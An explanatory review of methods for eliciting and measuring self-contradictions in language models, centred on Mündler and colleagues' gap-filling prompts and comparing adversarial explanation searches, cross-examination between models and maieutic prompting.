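# Making Language Models Contradict Themselves: Constrained Sentence Pairs as a Test of Consistency

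## What counts as a self-contradiction

A language model contradicts itself when it produces two sentences about the same thing that cannot both be true. Researchers can look for such pairs by asking a model to write about the same point twice. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) tried this on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They asked it about William T. Freeman, an MIT professor who works on computer vision, and its description included the sentence "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." When they then showed it the start of the same description and asked for a next sentence about his birth, it wrote "He was born in 1960."

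This is a test of consistency rather than knowledge. A reader can see that something is wrong without looking up Freeman's birthday, and that is most of the method's appeal. False statements by language models (hallucinations) take a lot of work to check against outside sources, and sometimes no source exists. People tend to conclude from a pair like this that the model said something false, and sometimes also that it holds inconsistent beliefs, which assumes that it has beliefs. Both conclusions require that the two sentences really conflict, and a surprising number of pairs only appear to.

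### How one model comes to write two different sentences

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. This procedure is called sampling when the program picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Two sampled runs from the same prompt can diverge wherever more than one token has a substantial probability, which is likely when the model writes a birth year.

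Temperature controls how randomly the program picks a token. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where T is the temperature. As *Decoding Decoded* (2024) explains, a higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one favours the probable tokens even more. For example, if three candidate years have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5. At 2, the leading year drops to 47%. By convention, a temperature of 0 means that the program always picks the most probable token.

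People sample from language models because methods that seek the most probable text produce bland or incoherent writing and get stuck in loops, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Mündler and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, the default in OpenAI's API, for the original descriptions. For the second sentence, they used 0 with ChatGPT and GPT-4 but kept 1.0 with two open models, Llama2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, to avoid repetitive text. The 1960 in the Freeman pair is therefore ChatGPT's most probable choice at each token, given the second prompt. The 1955 was sampled, so it may or may not have been the most probable choice.

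A triple is a fact split into subject, relation and object, so that "He was born in 1960" becomes (He; was born; in 1960). A sentence can contain several triples, and sentences in the main test set of Mündler and colleagues averaged 1.6. Two accounts of the same fact share a subject and a relation but can differ in the object, which is where they clash. The second prompt therefore gives the model the subject and relation and asks for a sentence that adds the object.

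### Contradiction, negation and difference

"Cannot both be true" is a broader standard than some logicians use. They reserve the word "contradiction" for a statement and its negation, such as "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting", the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Exactly one of those two statements must be true. Contraries also cannot both be true, but they can both be false. In an example from an older edition of the same entry, a dog cannot be both black and white but may be neither.

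The Freeman sentences are contraries. Mündler and colleagues checked his Wikipedia page, which gave his birth year as 1957, so both sentences were wrong. We should expect contraries when a model fills in an object such as a birth year twice, because there are many possible values and the model gives one of them each time. One of the two sentences can still be right. Vicuna-13B correctly wrote that the television series *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix, but then wrote that it debuted on Netflix in 2011.

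In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) count two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". They rejected a stricter standard, on which no possible world makes both sentences true, as too narrow to be useful. They tag "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as contradictory, although each could have sold the other a boat. They also count clashes between reported claims, such as eyewitnesses who said that a man had jumped the turnstile at a London station and leaked documents suggesting that he walked in. That pair would not meet the stricter standard, because both sentences can accurately report what their sources claimed. The looser standard matches how people read, but likelihood comes in degrees, so two careful readers can draw the line in different places.

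Even the Freeman pair is a contradiction only given the background knowledge that a person is born only once. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008) made this dependence explicit in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*. They focused on cases where two statements, T and H, are compatible by themselves, but one of them together with background knowledge K rules out the other, written (K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H or (K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T. Their example is "Mozart was born in Salzburg" against "Mozart was born in Vienna". To see the contradiction, a reader must know that both sentences are about the same Mozart, that people have only one birthplace, and that Salzburg and Vienna are different cities, neither inside the other.

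Relations like "was born in" are functional, meaning that each subject has only one object. If R(x, y₁) and R(x, y₂) both hold, then y₁ = y₂. "Visited" is not functional, so "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" do not contradict each other.

Even when a relation is functional, two different values may not conflict. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Austria" give different amounts of detail about one fact, and "renal failure" and "kidney failure" are two names for one cause of death. A birth year and a birthplace are also compatible, though both can follow the words "was born". If ChatGPT had completed (He; was born; _) with "in the United States", the new sentence would have agreed with its first sentence about Freeman. The conference slides *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2024) show a model contradicting itself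 about the town where the Canadian historian Thomas Chapais was born, giving first Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec, and then Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie, Quebec. The repaired sentence, "He was born in Quebec", leaves out the town and is compatible with both.

Ritter and colleagues also measured how often apparent contradictions are genuine. They took facts that a program had extracted from 117 million web pages, kept the 20 relations that their software rated most likely to be functional, and hand-checked a sample of 8,844 pairs with the same subject and relation but different objects. Only 110 pairs, or 1.2%, were genuine contradictions. This figure doesn't predict the rate for language models, because web pages have many authors writing about many people who happen to share a name, and a quarter of the 20 relations turned out not to be functional. But it is a good reason not to count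 every mismatched object as a contradiction. Among the pairs that their finished system wrongly flagged, the most common cause, at 49%, was a subject that could refer to more than one thing.

### The same subject, time and event

The best-known version of the subject problem comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the SNLI dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs and had to decide how to treat pairs like "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic." These sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking.

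No single assumption about whether two sentences describe the same event works for every pair. If annotators never assume a shared event, only universal claims can lead to a contradiction. If they always assume one, the statement that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the Supreme Court contradicts a remark about having a sandwich for lunch, since one event cannot be both.

Bowman and colleagues addressed this problem by fixing the scene before anyone wrote the second sentence. Workers received the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could safely assume the dog was the main thing in the picture and write a false caption about that dog. Bowman and colleagues claim only that this greatly reduces the problem. *A Broad-Coverage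 Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the exercise to other genres of text. The boat problem was again a worry, and annotators again agreed well after some piloting of the instructions. People can evidently learn to agree on what counts as the same event, but what they learn is still a convention.

Some events are so distinctive that we don't need a convention to decide whether two sentences describe the same one. De Marneffe and colleagues compare two pairs of sentences. The first pair puts President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and in Washington, which is a contradiction because he was killed only once. The second pair reports attacks on Iraqi soldiers, one near Beiji and one near Adhaim. Attacks in Iraq were frequent at the time, so the sentences probably describe different ones.

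The time each sentence refers to needs the same care. In another example from de Marneffe and colleagues, one text reports that an explosion in Qana killed more than 50 civilians and another reports 28 confirmed dead "thus far". They label the pair contradictory, but a death toll rises, and both reports could have been correct when they were written. Pairs from language models can have the same problem. Mündler and colleagues list as a self-contradiction two sentences from Vicuna-13B, one saying that a song reached number 9 on the Billboard Hot 100 and the other that it reached number 21. A song can be at 21 one week and at 9 a few weeks later, so the sentences conflict only if "reached" means the highest position, which is the natural reading but not the only one.

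### The definition for language models

Mündler and colleagues define self-contradiction so that both sentences share a subject. In their definition, LM(· | c) is the model's probability distribution over sentences given a context c. Two sentences x and x′, both drawn from LM(· | c), form a self-contradiction of the model when they are logically inconsistent. Logical inconsistency here has to include conflicts that depend on the kind of background knowledge Ritter and colleagues describe. Both sentences must come from the same model. If a model disagrees with an encyclopedia, one of them is wrong, but the model has not contradicted itself.

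The context serves the same purpose as the caption in SNLI. It contains the entity (Freeman), the text that precedes the sentence, and the subject and relation of one triple. This makes confusion between people with the same name less likely than if only a name like "John Smith" were given. Some entities in the test set also have a label, such as "John Holt (author)" and "Corey Parker (actor)".

The experiment does not quite follow the definition, because x and x′ come from two different distributions. ChatGPT wrote the 1955 sentence in response to a general request to tell the user about Freeman, before there was any triple to put in a context. It wrote the 1960 sentence in response to the gap-filling prompt, at a different temperature. This does not affect whether the sentences conflict, because what each one claims about Freeman does not depend on its prompt. It matters more to anyone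 who treats the pair as two draws from a single distribution and infers something about the model from their disagreement.

The definition also covers only alternatives for the same position in a text. The two Freeman sentences are alternatives for one position in a description, so a user who asks once will see only one of them. Mündler and colleagues leave conflicts between distant passages of a single text to future work, though one of their own examples contains such a conflict. GPT-4 began a description of the French cardinal François Richard by saying that he served as Archbishop of Paris from 1886, and several sentences later said that he became Archbishop in January 1887. The contradictory pair they report for this text is about the year he became a cardinal (1890 in one version, 1896 in the other). The method does not compare the two dates for the archbishopric, because it compares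 each sentence only with its own alternative.

The definition also does not cover reasoning that fails to support its own answer. An annotation guide in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) illustrates this with a question about who "she" is when a cleaner got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The sample reasoning states that the farmer brought the dirt, then concludes that "she" is the cleaner. The conflict is between a premise and a conclusion within one response, so finding it requires following an argument. A contradictory pair has no argument to follow, because it consists only of two answers to what is meant to be the same question.

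Finally, the constraint that Mündler and colleagues use is a set of instructions in the prompt. Programmers often use "constrained generation" for a different method, in which software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero so that the output has to fit, say, a fixed list of words or a grammar. Prompt instructions don't require access to those probabilities, so they also work on models that outsiders can reach only by sending text and reading the reply. But the model may not follow the instructions. It may give a birthplace when the first sentence gave a year, or change the subject, so somebody still has to check that the two sentences are about the same thing.

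## How a prompt forces a comparable second sentence

When a prompt fixes more of the second sentence, we can be surer that it concerns the same fact as the first, but the model has fewer ways to contradict itself. Mündler and colleagues fix everything about a fact except its object. They apply this rule mechanically to every sentence of a text, so nobody has to guess in advance where the model might make a mistake.

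### From a description to a list of gaps

The procedure starts with the request "Please tell me about t", where t is the name of an entity such as a person or a song. In the slides by Mündler and colleagues, t is Thomas Chapais, the Canadian historian who was given two different birthplaces. The generator (the model being tested for consistency) replied with eleven sentences. In the first, it described him as a historian and judge. In the second, it gave his birthplace as Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec, and added that he studied law at Université Laval.

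A program splits this reply into sentences and passes each one to CompactIE, a system that extracts triples from ordinary text. CompactIE first marks the phrases that could serve as a subject, relation or object, and then links them. The sentence about Chapais's birth should yield two triples, roughly (He; was born in; Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec) and (He; studied law at; Université Laval). CompactIE takes each relation from the words of the sentence rather than from a fixed list, so the generator's phrasing determines what the second prompt will be about.

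For each triple, the program throws away the object and keeps the rest as a context. If x_i is the i-th sentence and s and r are the subject and relation of one of its triples, the context is

c = (t, x_1 … x_{i−1}, s, r).

The generator then writes a new sentence x′_i from a prompt built on c, and the program stores x_i, x′_i and c together for a judge to examine later. Sentences average about 1.6 triples, so a description of eleven sentences should produce about 18 second sentences.

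### What the model sees the second time

The prompt for Chapais's birthplace contains his name, the one sentence that came before the original sentence, and the gap (He; was born in; _). The model must continue the description with a sentence that fills the gap. The prompt leaves out the original sentence and everything after it, so the model can't copy its first answer.

The preceding text identifies "He" and shows how much of the description has already been given. Without it, a later gap such as (He; served in; _) could refer to anyone, or to any of the posts Chapais supposedly held. The name matters most for the first sentence of a description, because that sentence has no preceding text.

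Mündler and colleagues also ask the model to include as little other information as possible. If the second sentence gave a birthplace, a birth date and the names of both parents, most of that would have no counterpart in the original sentence, and a judge would have to pick out the one claim that matters. A short sentence is easier to judge, but it leaves out any further contradictions that a longer one would have contained.

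Two more parts of the prompt specify the form of the answer. A system message, which comes before the user's request, gives the model the role of writing the next sentence of a description. Three demonstrations, or finished examples of the task, then show that the answer should be one ordinary sentence. Without them, a model could reasonably respond to a request to "fill the gap" with only a place name or with a whole paragraph.

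This wording assumes that the text describes some entity. For question answering, Mündler and colleagues use a more generic version, with the user's question in place of the entity's name. Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model answers that it opened in 1932. The second prompt would contain the question, any part of the answer that came before that sentence, and the gap (The bridge; opened in; _), but not the date 1932. Short answers have little preceding text, so the model has to identify the subject mainly from the question.

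### Too little constraint and too much

Mündler and colleagues compared gap-filling with three other ways of getting a second sentence from ChatGPT. The percentages are self-contradiction rates, the share of sentences with at least one contradictory pair.

| Method | What the model works from | Self-contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The preceding text | 5.1% |
| Rephrasing | The original sentence | 0.2% |
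| Self-written questions | Questions that the model wrote about the original sentence | 10.3% |
| Gap-filling | The preceding text, subject and relation | 17.7% |

Asking the model only to continue the text constrains the second sentence too little. After a sentence that introduces Chapais as a historian and judge, the model can write about his education, his books or his time in politics, and none of these can conflict with a birthplace. Contradictions still turn up in 5.1% of sentences, presumably because short biographies tend to follow the same order. Their second sentence is often about the person's birth, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

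Asking the model to rephrase a sentence constrains the second sentence too tightly to test consistency well. The prompt gives the model the answer and tells it to keep the meaning, so it only has to repeat the place name, which ChatGPT almost always did. The 0.2% contradiction rate still roughly indicates how many contradictions come from sloppy paraphrasing or from a judge who sees conflicts that aren't there. But two paraphrases are about the easiest pair to judge, so false alarms may be more common among pairs from the other methods.

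Questions that the model writes itself come closest to gap-filling. A good question, such as "Where was Chapais born?", fixes the subject and relation and leaves the object open, as a gap does. But the model can also write a bad question. "Was Chapais born in Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu?" gives away the answer, while "What is known about his early life?" invites a reply about something else. The same method can therefore constrain the reply too much for one sentence and too little for the next. An extraction program also makes mistakes, but it always removes the object.

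### What the comparison supports

The gap between 0.2% and 17.7% is too large to come from minor flaws in the method. Gap-filling's lead over self-written questions is less certain, because gap-filling gets more than one try at many sentences.

At 1.6 triples per sentence, 1,000 sentences produce 1,600 pairs. Gap-filling's rate of 17.7% means that 177 of those sentences have at least one contradictory pair. If each of the 177 has exactly one, about 11% of the pairs are contradictory, and the share is higher if some have two. A method that made one attempt per sentence with that success rate would score about 11%, barely above the 10.3% for self-written questions. So if the questions produced only one comparison per sentence, most of gap-filling's advantage over them could come from its extra attempts. Even at 11%, gap-filling's rate would be about double continuation's 5.1%.

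The number of attempts also matters when comparing models. The procedure has three chances to find a conflict with a sentence that contains three facts, but only one with a sentence that contains a single fact. A model that puts more facts in each sentence will therefore tend to have a higher share of contradictory sentences, even if it is as reliable on each fact as the other model. Reporting the share of contradictory pairs as well would fix this.

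All four rates also depend on who decided that the pairs were contradictory, and they are comparable only if the same standard applied to each method. That standard matters most for gap-filling, because its pairs are close enough in subject to look contradictory when they aren't, whereas a continuation about Chapais's books plainly has nothing to do with his birthplace.

A higher contradiction rate doesn't necessarily make a prompt better. Instructing the model to change the facts could push the rate close to 100%. Gap-filling's 17.7% is a good result to the extent that the paired sentences concern the same fact and the prompt didn't cause errors the model would otherwise have avoided. Gap-filling does push the model slightly towards error, because it requires an object even when the model has no good one.

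Mündler and colleagues write in their abstract that self-contradictions occur in 17.7% of all sentences produced by ChatGPT. With the continuation prompt, the figure would have been 5.1%. Both figures depend on the prompt as well as the model, so neither is the rate at which ChatGPT contradicts itself in general.

### Gaps that are still too wide

Even with gap-filling, a prompt can under-constrain the second sentence. In the description of Chapais, the model wrote that he was appointed to the Senate of Canada in 1908, then that he was appointed first chairman of the National Battlefields Commission in the same year, and later that he was appointed a judge. The gap (Chapais; was appointed; _) therefore has three compatible answers in the same text. The gap alone doesn't specify which appointment is meant, though the preceding text may steer the model towards the right one.

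The split into triples also determines which part of a sentence the pair tests. In the sentence about the Senate, the doubtful part is arguably the year. If the extraction program returns (Chapais; was appointed to; the Senate of Canada), the missing object is an institution. The model can fill the blank with "the Senate" and omit the year, and the request for little other information encourages this. The pair will then look consistent even if the model would have given a different year when asked for one. A triple that included the date in its object would test the date.

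Small words matter for the same reason. The gap for Chapais, (He; was born in; _), is only a little narrower than Freeman's, (He; was born; _), because either "1858" or "Quebec" could fill it. A prompt could specify the kind of answer, for example "a town" or "a year". That would produce fewer mismatched pairs, but a person or another program would have to choose the right kind for each triple.

These failures mostly lower the rate, because they turn a possible conflict into two sentences about different things. They raise it only when a judge mistakes such a pair for a contradiction.

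### One random answer and one fixed answer

For ChatGPT and GPT-4, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 makes the second sentence nearly repeatable and keeps unlikely words out of it. A small calculation shows that this change also reduces the number of contradictions.

In the earlier example, three birth years have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If these stay the same under both prompts and each year is a single token, a second sentence generated at a temperature of 0 always contains the most likely year. The first sentence, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, contains that year 60% of the time, so the two conflict 40% of the time. If both were sampled at 1.0, they would agree with a probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 and conflict 54% of the time.

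The same holds for any set of probabilities. If p_max is the largest of them, the chance of a conflict is 1 − p_max with one fixed answer and 1 − Σ p_i² with two random ones. Since Σ p_i² cannot exceed p_max, fixing the second answer never makes a conflict more likely.

Llama2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-13B stayed at 1.0 and were therefore tested under harder conditions, so comparing them with the two OpenAI models partly reflects the settings. The size of the effect depends on how spread out the probabilities are. For a model that puts 95% on one year and 5% on another, the chance of a conflict is 5% if one answer is fixed at the more likely year and the other is random, and 9.5% if both are random.

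When the second answer is fixed, a first sentence that contains the leading year always passes. In the example with three years, the procedure finds no contradiction in 60% of descriptions, although the model is equally uncertain about the year in all of them. Sampling several second sentences at random for each gap would catch more of these cases but take more computation. A later section discusses what a fixed answer implies about the model's uncertainty.

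### False text in the prompt

The preceding text comes from the generator and stays in the prompt even if it is wrong. When the model wrote Chapais's birthplace for the second time, the prompt called him "a Canadian historian and judge". The repaired description at the end of Mündler and colleagues' example omits the words "and judge", along with five of the eleven sentences, including both sentences about his career as a judge. This suggests that the framework found conflicts there too, and that the birthplace prompt included a claim the model did not reliably repeat.

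A mistake about a person's profession probably has little effect on the birthplace the model gives, but other mistakes look worse. In one example from Mündler and colleagues, the preceding text presents "American Life" as a song by the rock band Yes, which looks like a mistake for Madonna's song of that title. The model then has to continue a description of a song that may not exist.

False text like this can hide a contradiction. In the tenth sentence about Chapais, he serves as a judge from 1920 until he retires in 1933. The text before it has him leaving the Senate in 1920 and then becoming a judge. A model that follows that text will probably write 1920 again, and the pair will look consistent. If asked without that text when Chapais became a judge, the same model might give a different year or answer that he never was one.

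A false premise can also lead the model to contradict itself. Since no true answer exists, the model may invent one object in the original text and another in the gap. The contradiction is real, but the original mistake is in an earlier sentence outside the pair.

Removing the preceding text would also cause problems, because some sentences can't be understood without it. For a simple fact, a program could replace "He" with "Thomas Chapais" and drop everything else, but "He served in that role" would still leave the role unclear. A cautious tester could run the prompt with and without the preceding text and be suspicious of any pair that is contradictory in only one version.

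### Which entities get tested

The procedure needs a description, but models sometimes respond with a refusal instead. Mündler and colleagues dropped entities when this happened. This is sensible in a study of contradictions, since a refusal contains no facts to compare, but it means the rates apply only to entities the models described.

Testing only on people whom both models will describe can be unfair to a cautious model. Suppose two models are each asked about the same 100 obscure people. The first describes all of them and contradicts itself about most. The second declines 80 of the requests and describes the other 20 people consistently. The test then covers only those 20, so it leaves out the first model's contradictions about the other 80 and gives the second model no credit for avoiding such contradictions by declining.

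The gap-filling prompt has a similar limitation for single facts, because it doesn't offer "I don't know" as an answer. A model with information about Chapais's career but none about his birthplace would still have to name a place. The later discussion of uncertainty covers how this affects the interpretation of a contradiction.

### Two prompts and one definition

The use of two prompts departs from the formal definition, which draws both sentences from one context. Leaving out the temperatures, the demonstrations and the other instructions, the two steps are

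x_i ~ gLM(· | "Please tell me about t", x_1 … x_{i−1})

x′_i ~ gLM(· | gap-filling prompt for t, x_1 … x_{i−1}, s, r)

where gLM is the generator. The subject s and relation r come out of x_i, so the context in the definition does not exist until the first sentence does. In that sentence the model brought up Chapais's birthplace by itself. It might have skipped the subject, or written only "Quebec". In the second sentence it had to fill the blank. A model might well be more careful about what it volunteers than about what it supplies on demand, and then some contradictions would come from the change of task.

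A tester could easily measure how much the change of prompt matters by giving the gap-filling prompt twice at a temperature of 1.0 and comparing the two new sentences with each other and with the original. The two new sentences would meet the definition exactly. If they usually agree with each other but not with the original, the change of prompt is probably responsible. If they disagree with each other about as often as with the original, the change matters little.

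One clear advantage of the mixed design is that it checks the text the user received. Two answers to the gap-filling prompt could show that the model gives different birthplaces for Chapais, but they would not show which sentence in the description to distrust.

### What it costs

Mündler and colleagues report that detection used 79 times as many tokens as the original text. At that ratio, checking a 300-token description takes almost 24,000 tokens.

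Much of the computation in a method like this comes from repetition. Every gap needs its own prompt, with the system message, the demonstrations and all of the preceding text, and a judge then has to read the resulting pair. If a description has n sentences of equal length and one gap per sentence, its prompts repeat n(n − 1)/2 earlier sentences in total. For eleven sentences that is 55, and with 1.6 gaps per sentence it is 88, or eight times the length of the description. At the same rate, the repeated text for a 22-sentence description would be almost 17 times its length.

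The computation per token therefore rises as the text gets longer, unless the tester shortens the preceding text, which makes some pronouns unclear. Testing fewer gaps saves more computation. Someone checking a biography could start with the dates, places and offices, where two different answers are likely to conflict, and skip sentences like the last one about Chapais, which praises him as a leading authority on Canadian history.

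## Other ways to obtain contradictory text from a model

Gap-filling lets the model give the same answer twice. Other methods push it harder towards a contradiction, and some researchers simply tell a model to write one. A pair from any of these methods is evidence of inconsistency if a perfectly consistent model that follows its prompts would never have produced it. Otherwise, the pair shows only that the model followed its prompt.

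A model can therefore produce a contradiction when a prompt leaves the answers open, as when ChatGPT gave Freeman two birth years, or when a prompt instructs it to contradict something. People who build test sets often use instructed contradictions, and a collection of these is easy to mistake for a record of models' own errors.

### Searching for an input

A researcher can find contradictions without pressuring a model, by carefully choosing what to ask it. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) does this with a model that explains its own answers.

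The model performed natural language inference. It read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and wrote a short explanation of how they relate. A separate network then read only the explanation and labeled the pair entailment, contradiction or neutral. One premise described a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair, and the hypothesis was "A guy is outside in the snow." The model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside", and from this the separate network chose "entailment".

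Camburu and colleagues then looked for another hypothesis about the same premise that would make the model write the opposite. Their search has four steps:

1. Train a second model to do the task backwards. It reads a premise and an explanation, and writes a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation from the original model and build a list of statements that conflict with it. A program does this by deleting "not" or by moving the terms into a different sentence pattern, so that "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "dog is not animal".
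3. Give the backwards model the premise and each conflicting statement, and collect the hypotheses it writes.
4. Run the original model on the premise and each new hypothesis. If its new explanation matches a statement on the list word for word, keep the pair.

For the snowboarder, the search produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside." The model now generated "Snowboarding is not done outside", and the label changed to "contradiction". The new hypothesis is a shorter version of the old one, so if the old one follows from the premise, the new one must too.

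A consistent model would not have produced this pair. Only the backwards model receives the conflicting statements from step 2. The model under test receives an ordinary input each time, with no instruction to disagree with anything.

From 9,824 test cases, the search found 1,044 pairs of inconsistent explanations, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. One they judged unrealistic was "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% rate to all 540 distinct pairs gives about 443, or 4.51% of the number of test cases.

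This 4.51% isn't comparable to ChatGPT's 17.7%, because it measures how often a deliberate search succeeded, and the search could try many hypotheses for each case. When Camburu and colleagues read explanations by hand, they found no inconsistencies in the first 50 test cases, in 20 cases that mentioned women, or in any of the 16 that mentioned snowboarding. The model can contradict itself about snowboarding, but someone using it normally would rarely see this.

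The success rate also depends heavily on how good the search is. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, built their conflicting statements with ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge that includes opposites and distinct categories. Their program adds or removes a negation, swaps an adjective or adverb for its opposite, or replaces a noun at the end of a sentence with an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human". They ran the old search and the new one on the same model, WT5-base:

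| Search | Running time | Conflicting statements tried | Test cases with an inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence patterns | 10 days | 24 million | 2.19% |
| ConceptNet | 40 minutes | 88,000 | 12.88% |

Both rows use the same model, so the nearly sixfold increase comes entirely from the search. One of the new pairs was about a man riding a dirt bike in the desert. The model generated "A dirt bike is a motorbike" for the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", but "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" for the hypothesis "The man is riding a motorbike".

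The measured rate of contradictions depends on the search used to find them, so it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Jang and colleagues added relevant ConceptNet facts to the model's input, and the rate fell from 12.88% to 11.45%. They count a case as defended if their search no longer finds a conflict for it, but a better search might still find one.

Some of the accepted pairs are also not contradictions in the sense used here. In one of Camburu and colleagues' examples, the two explanations are "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" and "A man is a prisoner." Both can be true, because the man can be a prisoner even if the premise doesn't establish it. The program treats the two sentence patterns as conflicting because one goes with the label "neutral" and the other with "entailment". The pair still shows a problem with the reasoning of a system that is supposed to justify its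 labels.

According to Camburu and colleagues, when a model's explanations contradict each other, either the model made at least one decision badly or at least one explanation fails to describe how the model made its decision. They imagine a model that answers two questions about a picture of a dog. Asked whether there is an animal in the picture, it answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether it can see a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. These answers alone don't show what went wrong. The model may have detected the dog only when it processed the first question, in which case both explanations accurately describe what happened and the fault lies in the second decision. Or it may have detected the dog both times and explained one of its decisions badly.

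Some evidence supports the second possibility for the model that Camburu and colleagues tested. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) graded the model's explanations for the first 100 test cases. Where the label was right, only about 64% of the explanations were correct. The label network can apparently predict the right label from a bad explanation, probably because the explanation's wording tends to reveal the label.

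### Cross-examination

In a cross-examination, an examiner questions the model and may try to expose inconsistencies in its answers. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness for the same purpose. Language models play both examiner and witness, and a single model can play both with different prompts.

The examiner receives a claim that the other model (the examinee) made and writes questions about it. The examinee answers them one at a time. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, and then decides whether the claim is correct or incorrect. As examiner, GPT-3 is prompted to prove the claim wrong, while ChatGPT is prompted to verify it. The examinee's prompt is neutral and contains only an instruction to answer questions about its claim.

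In the main example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner concluded that the original claim was wrong.

This question works much like a gap-filling prompt, but the examiner can also ask about things that would have to be true if the claim were. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, it asked whether he is known for directing any films. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found questions of this type in 70% of GPT-3's correct detections and 87.5% of ChatGPT's. Gap-filling would miss a conflict that appears only between a claim and its implications.

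Since the examiner can ask anything, the answers are not guaranteed to conflict with the claim. Even the Hera example is debatable, because the examinee also answered that Hera is the goddess of marriage, and a religion can have several deities of marriage. "God of marriage" is a functional relation only if we assume that there is exactly one.

Treating each rejected claim as a contradiction has other problems. In 9% to 15% of examinations, depending on the models, the examiner never reached a clear verdict, and Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections. An examiner might also reject a claim because it can produce the right answer itself, even if the examinee never contradicted itself. This could easily happen when ChatGPT examines the much weaker LLaMA-7B. To count contradictions properly, someone would have to read the transcripts and pick out the contradictory pairs.

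However, the method worked well for finding false claims. GPT-3 examined its own answers to four sets of factual questions, three times each, and rejected a claim if it judged it false in at least two examinations. It caught 71% to 78% of the false claims (the recall), and 79% to 83% of the claims it rejected were false (the precision). When Cohen and colleagues instead asked GPT-3 whether it was sure, it caught only 18% to 23% of the false claims. Without the follow-up questions, the examinations' recall fell by about 6 to 7 percentage points.

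The method fails when the examinee repeats its mistake. For example, a model that had claimed an octahedron has eight vertices gave the same answer when asked how many it has. (An octahedron has six vertices and eight faces.) In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false answer during questioning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models may have sets of false facts that agree with one another. If so, asking more questions about the same topic won't necessarily expose the mistake.

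A contradiction that turns up in cross-examination is elicited, since a consistent examinee would have stood by its claim. But it is ambiguous in a way that a gap-filling pair is not. The gap-filling prompt hides the first answer, whereas the examinee sees its own claim along with questions about it, so if it then gives a different answer, it may be correcting itself. We don't usually call people inconsistent for changing their minds when someone asks them to think again. The transcript shows that the model did not stand by its first claim when questioned, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model would go on producing both answers.

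### Arguing both sides

Some prompts make opposing text almost certain. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) asks a model to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false. The method was meant to improve the answers of an unreliable model, an early version of GPT-3, rather than to measure its consistency.

For the statement "War cannot have a tie", one prompt ends with "True, because", and the model answers that in war there is always a victor and a loser. Another prompt ends with "False, because", so the model also gives a reason why the statement is false. Each reason then becomes a new statement, which may go through the same two prompts. With three reasons per verdict in the first round and one per verdict in the second, each original statement produces at most 6 + 12 = 18 reasons.

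A perfectly consistent model would also write reasons for both sides, because the prompts tell it to. These opposing reasons are therefore not evidence of inconsistency. They often don't contradict each other either, since there can be true considerations on both sides. In 50 cases where the method's final answer was wrong, six specialists rated the reasons it had accepted as true. They judged all of these reasons factual in 42% of the cases. Jung and colleagues found that many of the questions had no clear-cut answer.

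The method does contain a real consistency test, but it comes after the reasons. The program takes each reason E and asks the model whether E is true, and then whether its negation ¬E is true. Jung and colleagues call E "logically integral" if the model accepts one and rejects the other. GPT-3 failed this kind of test on a simple example, accepting both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. No prompt told it to accept both, so this contradiction was elicited. (A later section returns to negation tests.)

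The program also turns the two answers into a weight:

w_E = (p(True | E) − p(True | ¬E)) / (p(True | E) + p(True | ¬E))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 95% for E and 5% for ¬E, the weight is 0.9. If the probabilities are 65% and 35%, it is 0.3.

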